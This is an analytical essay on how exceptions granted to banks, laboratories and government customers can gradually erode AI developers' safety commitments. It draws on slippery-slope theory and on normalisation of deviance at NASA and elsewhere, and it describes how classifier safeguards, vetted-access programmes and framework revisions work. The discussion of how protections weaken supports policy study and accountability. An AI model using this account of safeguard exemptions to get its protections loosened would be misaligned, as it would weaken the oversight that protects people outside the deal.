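# How exceptions for enterprise and national security users can erode AI safety commitments

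## Safety commitments and the kinds of exception made to them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make public promises, or safety commitments, about how they will keep those models from causing serious harm. These commitments may cover what customers can use a model for, what protections it has, or when the company may train or release it. The companies also make exceptions, so a bank, a virology laboratory or an intelligence agency may get permission for uses forbidden to other customers, or a model with fewer protections.

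Each exception can have a good reason, but the worry is that enough of them could leave protections much weaker than the company first promised, without anyone having decided to weaken them that far. Others say exceptions make strict rules workable, since a rule that allows none for people with a legitimate need will not last long. They add that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the state uses AI. Judging between these views requires knowing what the companies promised, where they wrote it down, and what would count as taking it back.

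### Origin of the commitments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. These included having testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, guarding the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and containing severe risks, and four have joined since. These protocols, called safety frameworks, state which capabilities in a model trigger which protections. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. METR, the research group that introduced the idea, counted twelve by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

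Most of these commitments remain voluntary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a low score can reflect silence as well as inaction, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Much of the paper's criticism is that the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their commitments.

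The law now partly governs these commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though developers still write the framework themselves. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate governance framework for Californian and European requirements, and describes its main framework as also covering internal practices that go beyond the law.

### Where a commitment can sit

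An invented case helps here. A developer runs a classifier that stops its model from writing exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw in software into a way of breaking in. A bank's security team wants exactly such programs, so that it can attack the bank's own systems and learn which flaws matter. It asks the developer to turn the classifier off. (Real requests look much like this. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave selected customers a model for authorised security work that includes writing exploits.)

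Whether the developer would break a promise by agreeing depends on where it made the promise.

Developers make some of their safety commitments in usage policies, which list the uses forbidden to customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but it expressly allows testing on systems that the customer owns. A bank testing its own systems would therefore break no rule under a policy like this. Only the developer can change a usage policy, but anyone can read the new text. Sometimes the developer also announces the change. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, for example, announced a new section on malicious network compromise, in force from September 2025, and repeated the company's support for finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. Enforcement is harder to observe, because outsiders see little of how Anthropic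 chooses whether to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the policy.

The bank's problem comes from a safeguard, which is a technical or procedural protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names several: training the model to behave well, confining it to a sealed test environment, blocking some requests, and monitoring use. Classifiers are a blocking safeguard. In the design that Anthropic (2026) has described on its policy page since October 2024, separate machine-learning models check both the user's input and the main model's answer. They update a score as each piece of the answer appears, so the system can interrupt the answer partway. Other classifiers analyze the exchanges in more depth afterwards.

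Such a system scores text, and an exploit reads much the same whether the target belongs to the bank or to someone else. The safeguard therefore blocks some work that the usage policy allows. Anthropic acknowledges this by telling users that a block does not in itself indicate a violation, and in some fields it lets them apply for adjusted safeguards.

A developer can change a safeguard at any time without changing anything it has published. Customers might notice that a request that failed last week now succeeds, but everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to report. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that describes noteworthy changes to its protections, including temporary ones.

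Safety frameworks are the third place where companies make safety commitments, and they contain the most serious ones. A framework usually includes a release standard, which a model must meet before the company makes it available. The standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) depends on two levels of capability. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm, and its safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. These terms may change.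 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

Anthropic's framework uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of protections with higher numbers for more dangerous models. In 2023 the term covered both the models and the safeguards around them. From October 2024 it covered only the safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used it to describe current protections, but no longer to specify in advance what future models will need. "ASL-3" may therefore not mean the same thing in two editions of the policy.

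Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out this framework, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. Its policy page lists every edition since 2023. By mid-2026 the page offered marked-up comparisons for four of the revisions, but for the full rewrite of February 2026 it directed readers to an explanation instead. This still gives outsiders more information than they get about any safeguard. All twelve frameworks in METR's count include terms for their own revision, so a change to the text is not in itself a breach.

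The last place is the customer's contract. Standard terms tie the customer to the public policy as it changes. In the terms that Anthropic (2024) used for customers reaching its models through Google's cloud service, the usage policy was part of the contract and Anthropic could update it. Customers also had to help Anthropic verify who they were and what they were doing. A negotiated contract can instead loosen the public policy for one customer. Anthropic reserves this option for certain government bodies, provided that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Only the two parties need to see the terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. Weapons design or surveillance below that scale falls under the usage policy, and the officer's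 duty as written does not cover it.

### Three ways to relax a rule

The developer could make an exception for the bank as a named customer. It would add a clause to the bank's contract and switch the classifier off for the bank's accounts, without changing the protection on anyone else's. Government contracts that tailor the usage policy are exceptions of this kind. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use that such a contract might permit.

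The developer could also reduce the safeguard for a vetted class of users, so that any security team that proves its identity and purpose gets the model with the classifier off or turned down. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is one such vetted-access programme. The public can usually learn that a programme exists and roughly who qualifies, but its membership can grow from ten to ten thousand without the developer changing anything it has published.

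The remaining option is to change the rule for everyone, by retiring the classifier or deleting the commitment to run one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The 2026 edition separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

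The more users an exception affects, the easier it tends to be to see. A clause in a bank's contract affects one customer and almost nobody can read it, whereas a rewritten safety framework affects every user and anyone can object to it if the developer publishes it honestly. Counting exceptions is therefore a poor way to measure lost protection, because one rewritten framework may matter more than a hundred contracts, and the contracts may go unnoticed.

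The kinds of exception also interact, sometimes for the better. If a developer could not exempt the bank, every security team it serves would make the same complaint, and the easy response would be to weaken the classifier for everyone. Anthropic's October 2024 framework instead kept a demanding requirement for general access, where the safeguards had to withstand intensive attack by testers, and let trusted users have access under a combination of access controls and monitoring. The current edition lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among the protections against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic promises to maintain. An exemption granted on those terms complies with the commitment as written, but it may not provide the level of protection that people took the commitment to mean.

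### Telling erosion from adjustment

Erosion, in the sense that matters here, is a cumulative loss of protection that neither new evidence nor a substitute safeguard justifies. Four questions help to identify it:

1. Does protection fall against the original baseline, the level that the developer first promised?
2. Does a substitute safeguard make up for the fall?
3. Does new evidence justify it?
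4. Can the developer reverse it?

Changes to a commitment have to be measured against the original promise rather than the latest version, because each change in a series can look small beside the one before. The original promise can be hard to establish. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House commitments as often too vague to show what would satisfy them, and the scope of the commitments also changed. In July 2023 they applied to models more powerful than any the industry had then released. From September 2023 they applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The later wording is stricter for a company well behind the leaders, since the earlier wording might have covered none of its models. The comparison therefore has to allow for rewording that raises protection as well as rewording that lowers it.

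One safeguard can substitute for another only if it addresses the same danger. Anthropic's 2024 plans describe vetting a partner as a "compensating control" for adjusted safeguards. This is partly right for the bank, because vetting makes it unlikely that the person asking is a criminal. But vetting doesn't protect against a thief who steals an employee's login, or against an exploit that also works on other banks running the same software. Logging, named accounts and a restriction to the bank's own test systems would cover more of the risks the classifier covered.

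New evidence means evidence about how dangerous the model is or how well a safeguard works, so a customer's impatience does not count. Some cases are mixed. In 2024, after one round of its main evaluations had come in three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six. It argued that the shorter deadline produced rushed and worse tests. That could well be true, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would be likely to say the same thing, and an outsider would need to see the tests to know.

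Revoking a permission does not undo its results. The developer can switch the classifier back on in a minute, but it cannot recall the exploits that the bank's team has already saved. Anthropic's framework similarly distinguishes temporary from ongoing changes to its protections, and calls for a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing ones do not significantly raise risk. A reversible change can still cause harm, but it limits the damage from a mistake, so a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

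Applied to four versions of the bank's request, the questions give quite different results:

| Change to the exploit classifier | Below the baseline? | Substitute? | New evidence? | Reversible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off for the bank for 90 days, on its own test systems, with full logs | Slightly | Yes | None, and little needed | Yes; it lapses unless renewed | Adjustment |
| Off for all approved security firms, with monitoring and no end date | Yes, and further with each new member | Partly | None yet | Less so as firms come to rely on it | Depends on the vetting and on whether anyone reads the logs |
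| Off for everyone, after tests show that the model adds nothing to free tools | On paper | No | Yes | Yes, though a later model may need it back | Adjustment, if outsiders can check the tests |
| Off for everyone, because a rival has no such classifier | Yes | No | Disputed | In principle, but the rival would have to move too | Probably erosion |

The test is hardest to apply to the rival's case. If attackers can already get equally good exploits from the rival's model, this developer's classifier does prevent less harm than it used to. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis, and requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report in which it plays a major role. But protection has still fallen relative to the original baseline, and nothing has replaced it. The rival can also make the same argument about its own safeguards, citing this developer's decision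 as evidence.

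## How small, defensible exceptions can add up: the slippery-slope argument

A developer that turns off its exploit classifier for one bank, for 90 days and with full logs, has probably done nothing wrong. Someone might still object that this exception will make worse ones more likely. In "Slippery Slopes" (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer analysed this type of argument, calling the decision at hand the instant case and the feared later decision the danger case. Under his definition, which the economists Rizzo and Whitman quote in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), the person making the argument concedes that the instant case looks harmless and that words can distinguish it from the danger case. She claims only that allowing the instant case will "lead to, or increase the likelihood of" the danger case.

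Both concessions matter to the slippery-slope argument. If the bank's exemption were dangerous in itself, a critic could object to it directly, without predicting what it would lead to. And if nobody could tell the bank's request from a request to switch the classifier off for everyone, approving one would already mean approving the other. Someone making the strongest form of the argument accepts that a sensible person could draw a line between the two cases, but predicts that the people who make the later decisions won't draw it there.

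In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you find appealing materially raises the probability that others will make a decision you oppose. The word "others" matters because the staff who approve the bank's exemption may understand its limits well but have left the company by the time somebody stretches them.

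### How one exception makes the next more likely

Volokh describes several slippery-slope processes, which work under different conditions. He wrote mainly about voters, legislatures and courts, so applying his account to an AI company takes some extrapolation, and most of the AI examples below are hypothetical.

One exception can lower the cost of another. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three fifths want cameras with it. But 30% of the people who want cameras of either kind think they cost too much, so a proposal for the full system fails with 42% of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56%. A few years later, cost is no longer an objection because the cameras are already up, and face recognition passes with 60%. No voter has changed their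 mind about surveillance, but those who wanted only plain cameras helped bring about the outcome they liked least.

The bank's exemption could work the same way. To grant it, the developer has to build a switch that turns the classifier off for a single account, draft the contract terms and train someone to read the logs. Once that work is done, exempting the next bank takes little more than signing a contract. An executive who opposed the first exemption because the engineering wasn't worth the trouble could support the next twenty without believing they were any safer.

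Volokh treats this as one case of a wider pattern, in which some people prefer either extreme to the compromise. Fairness can have the same effect as cost. A voter who dislikes state funding for private schools may still prefer funding all of them to funding only the secular ones. Likewise, a manager who wanted no exemptions may prefer exempting two competing banks to exempting only one of them.

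Exceptions can also change what people believe is acceptable. Few people have time to work out for themselves whether a practice is sound, so they take its existence as some evidence that a competent person approved it. Volokh thinks this is often reasonable, but people remember the practice better than the reasons for it. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police collect, without a warrant, the telephone numbers that a person had dialled. It reasoned in part that customers see these numbers on their bills and so know that the phone company records them. When Americans debated the tracking of Internet use in 2001, both sides argued from the telephone case but no longer discussed this part of the reasoning, which did not fit the Internet.

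The conditions on the bank's exemption could drop out just as easily. The original approval depended on the bank's own test systems, full logs and a 90-day limit. A year later a sales manager may remember it as "we turn the classifier off for security teams". Volokh adds that one or two exceptions leave people with the impression of a rule that has rare exceptions, but that after enough of them some will conclude that the exceptions are the rule. (Sociologists study a related process inside organisations under the name normalisation of deviance.)

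People's sense of what is moderate can also shift. In an experiment Volokh describes, half the participants thought a mid-range camera was a better buy than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, participants favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, once some customers have no classifier at all, a weakened classifier for everyone else may look like the middle option.

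Small changes can also add up through inattention. One is rarely worth the time it takes to study, and anyone who fights it may look petty. Volokh remarks that journalists seldom cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. People who would have objected to the whole change at once may therefore not object to any single step.

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% yearly risk of contributing to some serious harm. The developer grants twelve exceptions, each of which raises the existing risk by a tenth. Its reviewer compares each request only with the situation just before it, so she sees the same 10% increase every time and approves them all. After twelve exceptions the risk is 1% × 1.1¹², or about 3.1%, more than three times the baseline. If the developer had also set a ceiling of twice the baseline, it would have had to stop after seven exceptions, at 1.95%, because an eighth would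 have raised the risk to 2.14%.

The first exception adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and the twelfth adds nearly 0.29, though the reviewer records each as a 10% increase. These figures assume that the increases compound. If each exception added a flat 0.1 points, twelve would take the risk to 2.2%, and a good substitute safeguard could lower it again at any stage. In either case, a reviewer who compares the risk only with its level after the previous exception sets no limit on the total. A real reviewer would have a harder job, since nobody can measure a risk like this precisely enough to notice a 10% increase.

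Some exceptions create groups with an interest in further exceptions. In Volokh's example, a law legalises the sale of marijuana but bans advertising it. The new legal industry can then use its money, employees and friendly legislators to fight the advertising ban. A vetted-access programme could likewise produce customers who have built products around the less restricted model, and a team at the developer whose sales targets depend on those customers. Both groups will have a say when the company decides whether to widen or close the programme, while the strangers whom a stolen exploit might harm probably won't.

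Momentum depends on how strong a group looks, because legislators can't easily tell how powerful a lobby is and judge it by its last fight. When the House of Representatives passed a gun-control bill in 1991 over the opposition of the National Rifle Association, supporters took the vote as a sign that they could win more. *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* (2026), an opinion piece in the national security law publication Just Security, applied similar reasoning to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two contractual limits. It warned that if rival developers exploited Anthropic's refusal, every powerful customer would learn that pressure works. The piece appeared while the dispute was still going on, so it is a forecast and can't count as evidence that momentum followed.

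### Vague terms and sympathetic applicants

Rizzo and Whitman describe a slippery slope that an honest decision-maker could go down alone. It comes from an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain still leaves a heap, and anyone who keeps applying that premise will end up calling a single grain a heap.

Rules contain many words like "heap", whose clear cases shade gradually into unclear ones. Rizzo and Whitman place cases on a scale from 1, the clearest case for an action, to 0, the clearest case against it. Their decision-maker treats two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. She approves a case at 0.95. A case at 0.90 is similar, so she follows her precedent and approves it too, then one at 0.85, and so on. Seventeen steps after the first approval, she reaches a case at 0.10, next to the clear refusals. Her error is to assume that if one case resembles a second and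 the second resembles a third, the first must resemble the third.

Suppose a developer makes an exception for "authorised security testing". A bank testing its own systems qualifies. So does a consultancy that tests them at the bank's request, and perhaps a firm that tests software the bank rents from a supplier, with the bank's permission but not the supplier's. The exception could then easily extend to a firm that tests the same software at other companies, since any flaw would affect them too, and then to one that probes strangers' machines and tells the owners afterwards. Each firm resembles the one before, but the last is doing what the developer built the classifier to prevent. Just Security similarly criticises "lawful purposes" as a limit on military use, calling it too vague for a developer to verify.

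A slippery slope is more likely when the applicant is sympathetic. Rizzo and Whitman imagine judges who want to be kind to the person in front of them but also want a reputation for following precedent. At first, only the most soft-hearted judge will make an exception. The next judge can cite her decision, so being kind is less of a risk to his reputation, and after him a sterner judge can do the same. Each judge gets the satisfaction of being kind, while the harm from a less reliable rule is spread across everyone. The judges can therefore end up with more exceptions than most of them want.

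A developer's staff face a similar temptation to make an exception when a virologist tells them that a classifier keeps blocking her vaccine work. The employee who helps her sees the benefit right away, while any added risk falls on strangers.

Two exceptions can also do more harm together than apart. Rizzo and Whitman illustrate this with a hypothetical electorate in which 51% of voters would choose more generous welfare over the existing system, and a different 51% would then add tighter immigration rules, yet 98% prefer the original position to the two policies combined. Something similar could happen at an AI company with two committees. One exempts a laboratory from the biology classifier because the company will monitor how the laboratory uses the model. The other lets the laboratory opt out of monitoring because its research is confidential and the committee believes the classifier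 is still running. Each decision is reasonable given what the committee knew, but together they leave the laboratory with a model that has neither protection.

### Many customers, each with a small risk

Exceptions can add up even when none of them makes the next more likely. In a second invented example, a developer exempts 200 customers from its exploit classifier, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of serious misuse, independently of the others. The chance of a year with no serious misuse is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one case is about 63%. With ten customers, that chance would be about 5%.

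The exemptions account for all of those 63 percentage points only if the classifier would have stopped every case. Some customers would have misused the model despite the classifier, or used another tool, and a fair comparison would subtract those cases.

Strictly speaking, this is an accumulation of risk rather than a slippery slope. But a programme can grow from ten customers to 200 through admissions that each add half a percentage point or less to the yearly chance of serious misuse, and the developer will learn very little from its early record. With ten customers at 0.5% risk each, there would be about a 95% chance of a year without serious misuse. Even if each customer's true risk were 5%, ten times what the developer believed, that chance would still be about 60% in the first year. Volokh warns of a similar mistake in politics, where people credit a new law with good results that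 had other causes, and where the law's backers often take a leading part in judging it.

The customers' risks may not be independent, since customers may share a login system, a vetting procedure or a supplier. Correlation would leave the expected number of cases at one a year (200 × 0.5%) but make cases more likely to occur together. Suppose half of each customer's risk comes from a shared login system, and a thief who breaks into it can misuse all 200 accounts. The chance of at least one case in a year then falls from 63% to about 40%, but there is now a roughly 1 in 400 chance that all 200 customers suffer misuse together. If the whole risk were shared, the chance of any misuse in a year would be only 0.5%, but any misuse would affect all 200 customers at once.

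Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm, though a developer that tracked only the chance of an incident would see it as one. Banks can probably cope with one stolen exploit a year, but 200 in the same week could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage.

### The charge of fallacy

Volokh complains in Reason's *Slippery Slope June* that people often assert slippery-slope arguments as if they were conclusive, and just as often dismiss them as fallacies. Schauer, quoted in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, wrote that many of these arguments are exaggerated enough for "the cognoscenti to sneer" at all of them. One common exaggeration is to present a risk as a certainty.

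In a third invented example, a critic says that exempting the bank will end with no classifier for anyone. She names five steps by which the exemption would spread: to other banks, then all approved security firms, then firms that merely certify themselves, then all paying customers, and finally everybody. She thinks each step is 80% likely once the one before has happened. Each step is probable, but the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. By her own estimates, the odds are about two to one against her claim that the exemption will destroy the classifier.

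She still has an argument, because a one-in-three chance of losing a safeguard altogether is high. There is also a 51% chance that the developer extends the exception at least to firms that certify themselves, which would be bad even if it went no further.

The decision depends on how much the bank's exemption adds to the chance that the developer abandons the classifier. If that chance was 30% anyway, perhaps because a rival has no classifier, refusing the bank would achieve almost nothing. If it would otherwise have been 2%, the exemption accounts for nearly all of the danger. The result also depends heavily on how likely each step is. If each step has a 95% chance, the chance that they all happen is 77%, but at 50% a step it is 3%. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why each step is likely by pointing to a mechanism, such as falling costs or a vague term.

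A developer that plans to refuse the step that goes too far may not do so when the time comes. Rizzo and Whitman argue that earlier decisions affect how hard later ones are, and that different people often make the later ones. A developer's current leaders can't guarantee that their successors will have good sense.

The sceptic might also say that if the exemption leads to harm, it was never harmless, and the developer should have counted that harm from the start. Rizzo and Whitman agree that it should, and say that people overlook distant consequences until somebody points them out. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette is more critical of slippery-slope arguments. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, he holds that even when such an argument is cogent, some other argument, usually a better one, makes the same point without its drawbacks. The sums about twelve exceptions and 200 customers partly support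 him, since they are ordinary calculations of risk that anyone can follow without thinking of a slope. The critic's five steps are harder to replace, because they are a forecast of how people will react to earlier decisions.

For AI, the objection about learning seems to me*—*

and probably to most developers*—*the strongest. A later decision that looks bad today may look right when someone comes to make it, because by then the developer knows more. Rizzo and Whitman answer that earlier decisions help to create the circumstances in which the later one looks right, and that people can reasonably object to those circumstances in advance. This works against a developer that widens its programme because customers have come to depend on it. It doesn't work against one that widens the programme because two years of logs show that the classifier was blocking only harmless requests.

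### Where a slope stops

Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely when people are well informed, hold settled views and prefer the compromise to the far extreme. Suppose 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want plain ones and 30% want cameras with face recognition. The middle group can vote with the enthusiasts to install cameras, then with the opponents to block face recognition. Similarly, a developer can grant the bank's request without much worry if its safety staff hold a firm view of the request and have enough influence to approve it and refuse the next one.

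A slide is more likely where those conditions fail. Volokh expects attitudes to shift most easily when few people feel strongly about a subject, when it seems to need expert judgment, and when people trust the institution that decides. Rizzo and Whitman point to vague terms, disagreement about what a rule is for, and facts that a decision-maker can't establish even when the terms are clear. Someone who can't measure what the rule refers to will rely on precedent. Exceptions to AI safeguards fit this description fairly well because they are technical, the public sees few of them, and they depend on words such as "trusted" and "adequate".

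A clear stopping point can block the slide, though some hold better than others. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a rule against executing murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. The number settles individual cases, but people can still ask why the line isn't at 69. A line with a reason behind it is harder to move. For the bank, "systems the customer owns" is a fairly good line because someone can check ownership, and the owner's consent is what separates a security test from a break-in. The 90-day limit is more arbitrary, but it forces somebody to decide again.

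An arbitrary line can also hold if it is hard to change. The US Constitution protects eighteen-year-olds' right to vote, so a bare majority can't raise the voting age month by month. A line that the developer can quickly redraw offers much less protection, even if there is a good reason for where it was drawn.

Whitman (2005), in *The Constraining and Enabling Roles of Precedent*, calls precedent a double-edged sword. It discourages the first exception, because every earlier case followed the rule, but once several exceptions have been made, they help to justify the next. A developer could treat only its refusals as precedents, so that no applicant could cite an exception made for someone else. Rizzo and Whitman's analysis suggests that the developer would then risk granting too few exceptions instead of too many.

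### The cost of refusing every exception

A developer could avoid this risk by refusing the first exemption. The bank's security team would then search for flaws without the best available tool, and attackers might find some of them first. Volokh calls this kind of loss the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a first step that most people think worthwhile fails because enough of them fear what will follow. The loss is immediate, while the feared outcome may never happen. On the critic's figures, the classifier would have survived the exemption two times out of three.

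Refusing an exception can also backfire. Volokh notes that blocking a modest change sometimes makes a drastic one more likely, because it angers people who think something has to be done. Banks that can't get an exemption may press for a weaker classifier, or move to a rival that never had a classifier. Rizzo and Whitman see some value in a safety valve for this reason. For example, a person under eighteen can ask a court for legal independence in unusual circumstances, which may make an arbitrary age limit easier to accept.

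Volokh suggests a presumption against even small changes in areas where the feared outcome would be very bad. People would oppose a first step unless it had great benefits or was very unlikely to lead to further steps. The bank's 90-day exemption would probably pass this test, since its benefit is large and its limits are clear. An exemption with no end date for all approved security firms would need a much stronger justification.

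He also argues that a firm barrier further down the slope makes the first step easier to accept. Gun owners with a secure constitutional right to their weapons could support registration with less fear that it would lead to confiscation. By the same reasoning, a developer that bound itself to a ceiling on total risk could grant individual exceptions more freely, provided outsiders had good reason to believe the ceiling would hold.

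## How organisations come to accept departures from their own rules

A ceiling on total risk works only if people keep comparing their decisions with it. The reviewer who approved twelve exceptions by comparing each with the one before was hypothetical, but researchers have studied real organisations whose competent staff lost sight of the original standard in a similar way. The best-known case is NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

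Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, the second meant as a backup for the first. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

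In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the space shuttle accident to mistake rather than misconduct. She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from a standard as normal because they have accepted it before and no disaster followed. Vaughan had expected to confirm the official inquiry's account of managers who knowingly took a chance to keep to the schedule, because she was looking for an organisation that broke its own rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that the supposed violations had complied with NASA's rules, as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

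### How damaged seals became normal

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When the second shuttle flight came back with a burned ring in 1981, staff could have concluded that the joint didn't work as designed. Some NASA engineers had been objecting to the joint since 1977.

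Vaughan found that space shuttle engineers repeated the same sequence launch after launch. They noticed damage, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, which gave them a numerical standard. When the next shuttle returned safely, their decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage.

A single step could look reasonable. After the tenth flight, in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring about 0.28 inches thick. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at three times the motor's pressure. This was real engineering, and it showed a thin safety margin. But Thiokol was now asking whether a damaged ring would hold, whereas the design had assumed no damage.

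The Presidential Commission also went through the reviews that NASA held before each launch. Seven of the flights give a good idea of how the language changed:

| Flight | Deepest erosion of a ring | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches | Reviewers of the next flight did not discuss it |
| 10th, February 1984 | 0.040 inches | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 12th, August 1984 | 0.046 inches, with the first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
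| 15th, January 1985 | 0.038 inches, with the worst gas leakage so far | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches, with erosion of a backup ring too | Problem "closed", with a first argument for accepting damage to a backup ring |
| 20th, August 1985 | 0.064 inches | "Within experience base" |
| 23rd, November 1985 | 0.039 inches | "No 61-B flight anomalies" at the top review (61-B was this flight) |

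The damage did not get steadily worse, and several flights came back with none. But by late 1985 the reviewers had stopped comparing new damage with the design and were comparing it with earlier damage. The experience they cited included a ring that had lost nearly twice as much material as the maximum Thiokol had calculated, though it was in a different type of joint from the one that failed on *Challenger*.

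NASA also had a formal procedure for exceptions. Its rules required a backup for systems of this kind, and in December 1982 its staff accepted that the second ring might not seal. NASA issued a waiver in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Long afterwards, some documents at NASA and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a backup.

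In 1985, after further damage, a project manager waived a separate launch restriction before each remaining flight that year. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but Vaughan found that a NASA waiver was a signed document that officials issued after an extra review. NASA was therefore more like an AI developer with a proper exceptions process than one whose staff disregard the policy.

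The Commission and Vaughan agree about most of the damage and disagree mainly about motive. In Vaughan's favour, the engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had written the earlier assessments that called the risk acceptable. But Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most strongly, complained that she made the participants sound like puppets.

If managers gambled, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, honest successors would probably come to accept departures from the rules too. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book, NASA lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after its staff had come to accept foam from the fuel tank striking the wing. The accident seems to support her explanation, but she isn't an independent witness, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter of the accident report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

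### Why nobody saw the whole

People throughout NASA knew about the O-ring damage but did not realise how serious it had become. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialised departments and layers of management can conceal how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding anything. At NASA, a risk assessment started with thick packages of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level of review. By the top level it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer mentioned the ambiguities. Outside safety regulators inspected only occasionally, and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

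The signals were also confusing. Engineers would fix a problem, see several flights without damage and conclude that the fix had worked. Other damage seemed to have a cause that was unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, another burned ring no longer seemed unusual. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the rings, because eroded rings didn't cost money the way sunken boosters did.

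In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found a similar problem in the 1987 ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge. He traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbours and schedule. Managers in different departments had each tried to save money in their own area, and none could easily see how their decisions combined with everyone else's.

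### Why practice drifts towards danger

Structural secrecy helps to explain why people miss a drift, but not why the drift is towards danger. In Rasmussen's model, people can do a job in many ways within three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unbearable, or an accident can happen. Staff constantly try small variations. Management pushes them towards cheaper methods and they look for easier ones themselves, which tends to move them towards the accident boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while someone keeps it up.

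Having several safeguards can make the boundary harder to see. When staff bypass one, the others usually prevent any visible effect, so the staff conclude that they can manage without it. Whether they can depends on whether people elsewhere have kept the other safeguards in place. The imaginary laboratory that was subject to neither the biology classifier nor the monitoring is an example.

Some departures from the rules never go through an approval process. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook attributed the accident to practical drift, which he defined as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in the trade magazine ISHN).

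According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the task force's staff had never set up a procedure for telling the air component about the helicopters' missions, because they didn't consider the helicopter unit part of the operation. As an alternative to drift, Leveson, Allen and Storey explained the shootdown as the result of inadequate control over safety at every level of the organisation.

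### Applying the ideas to AI developers

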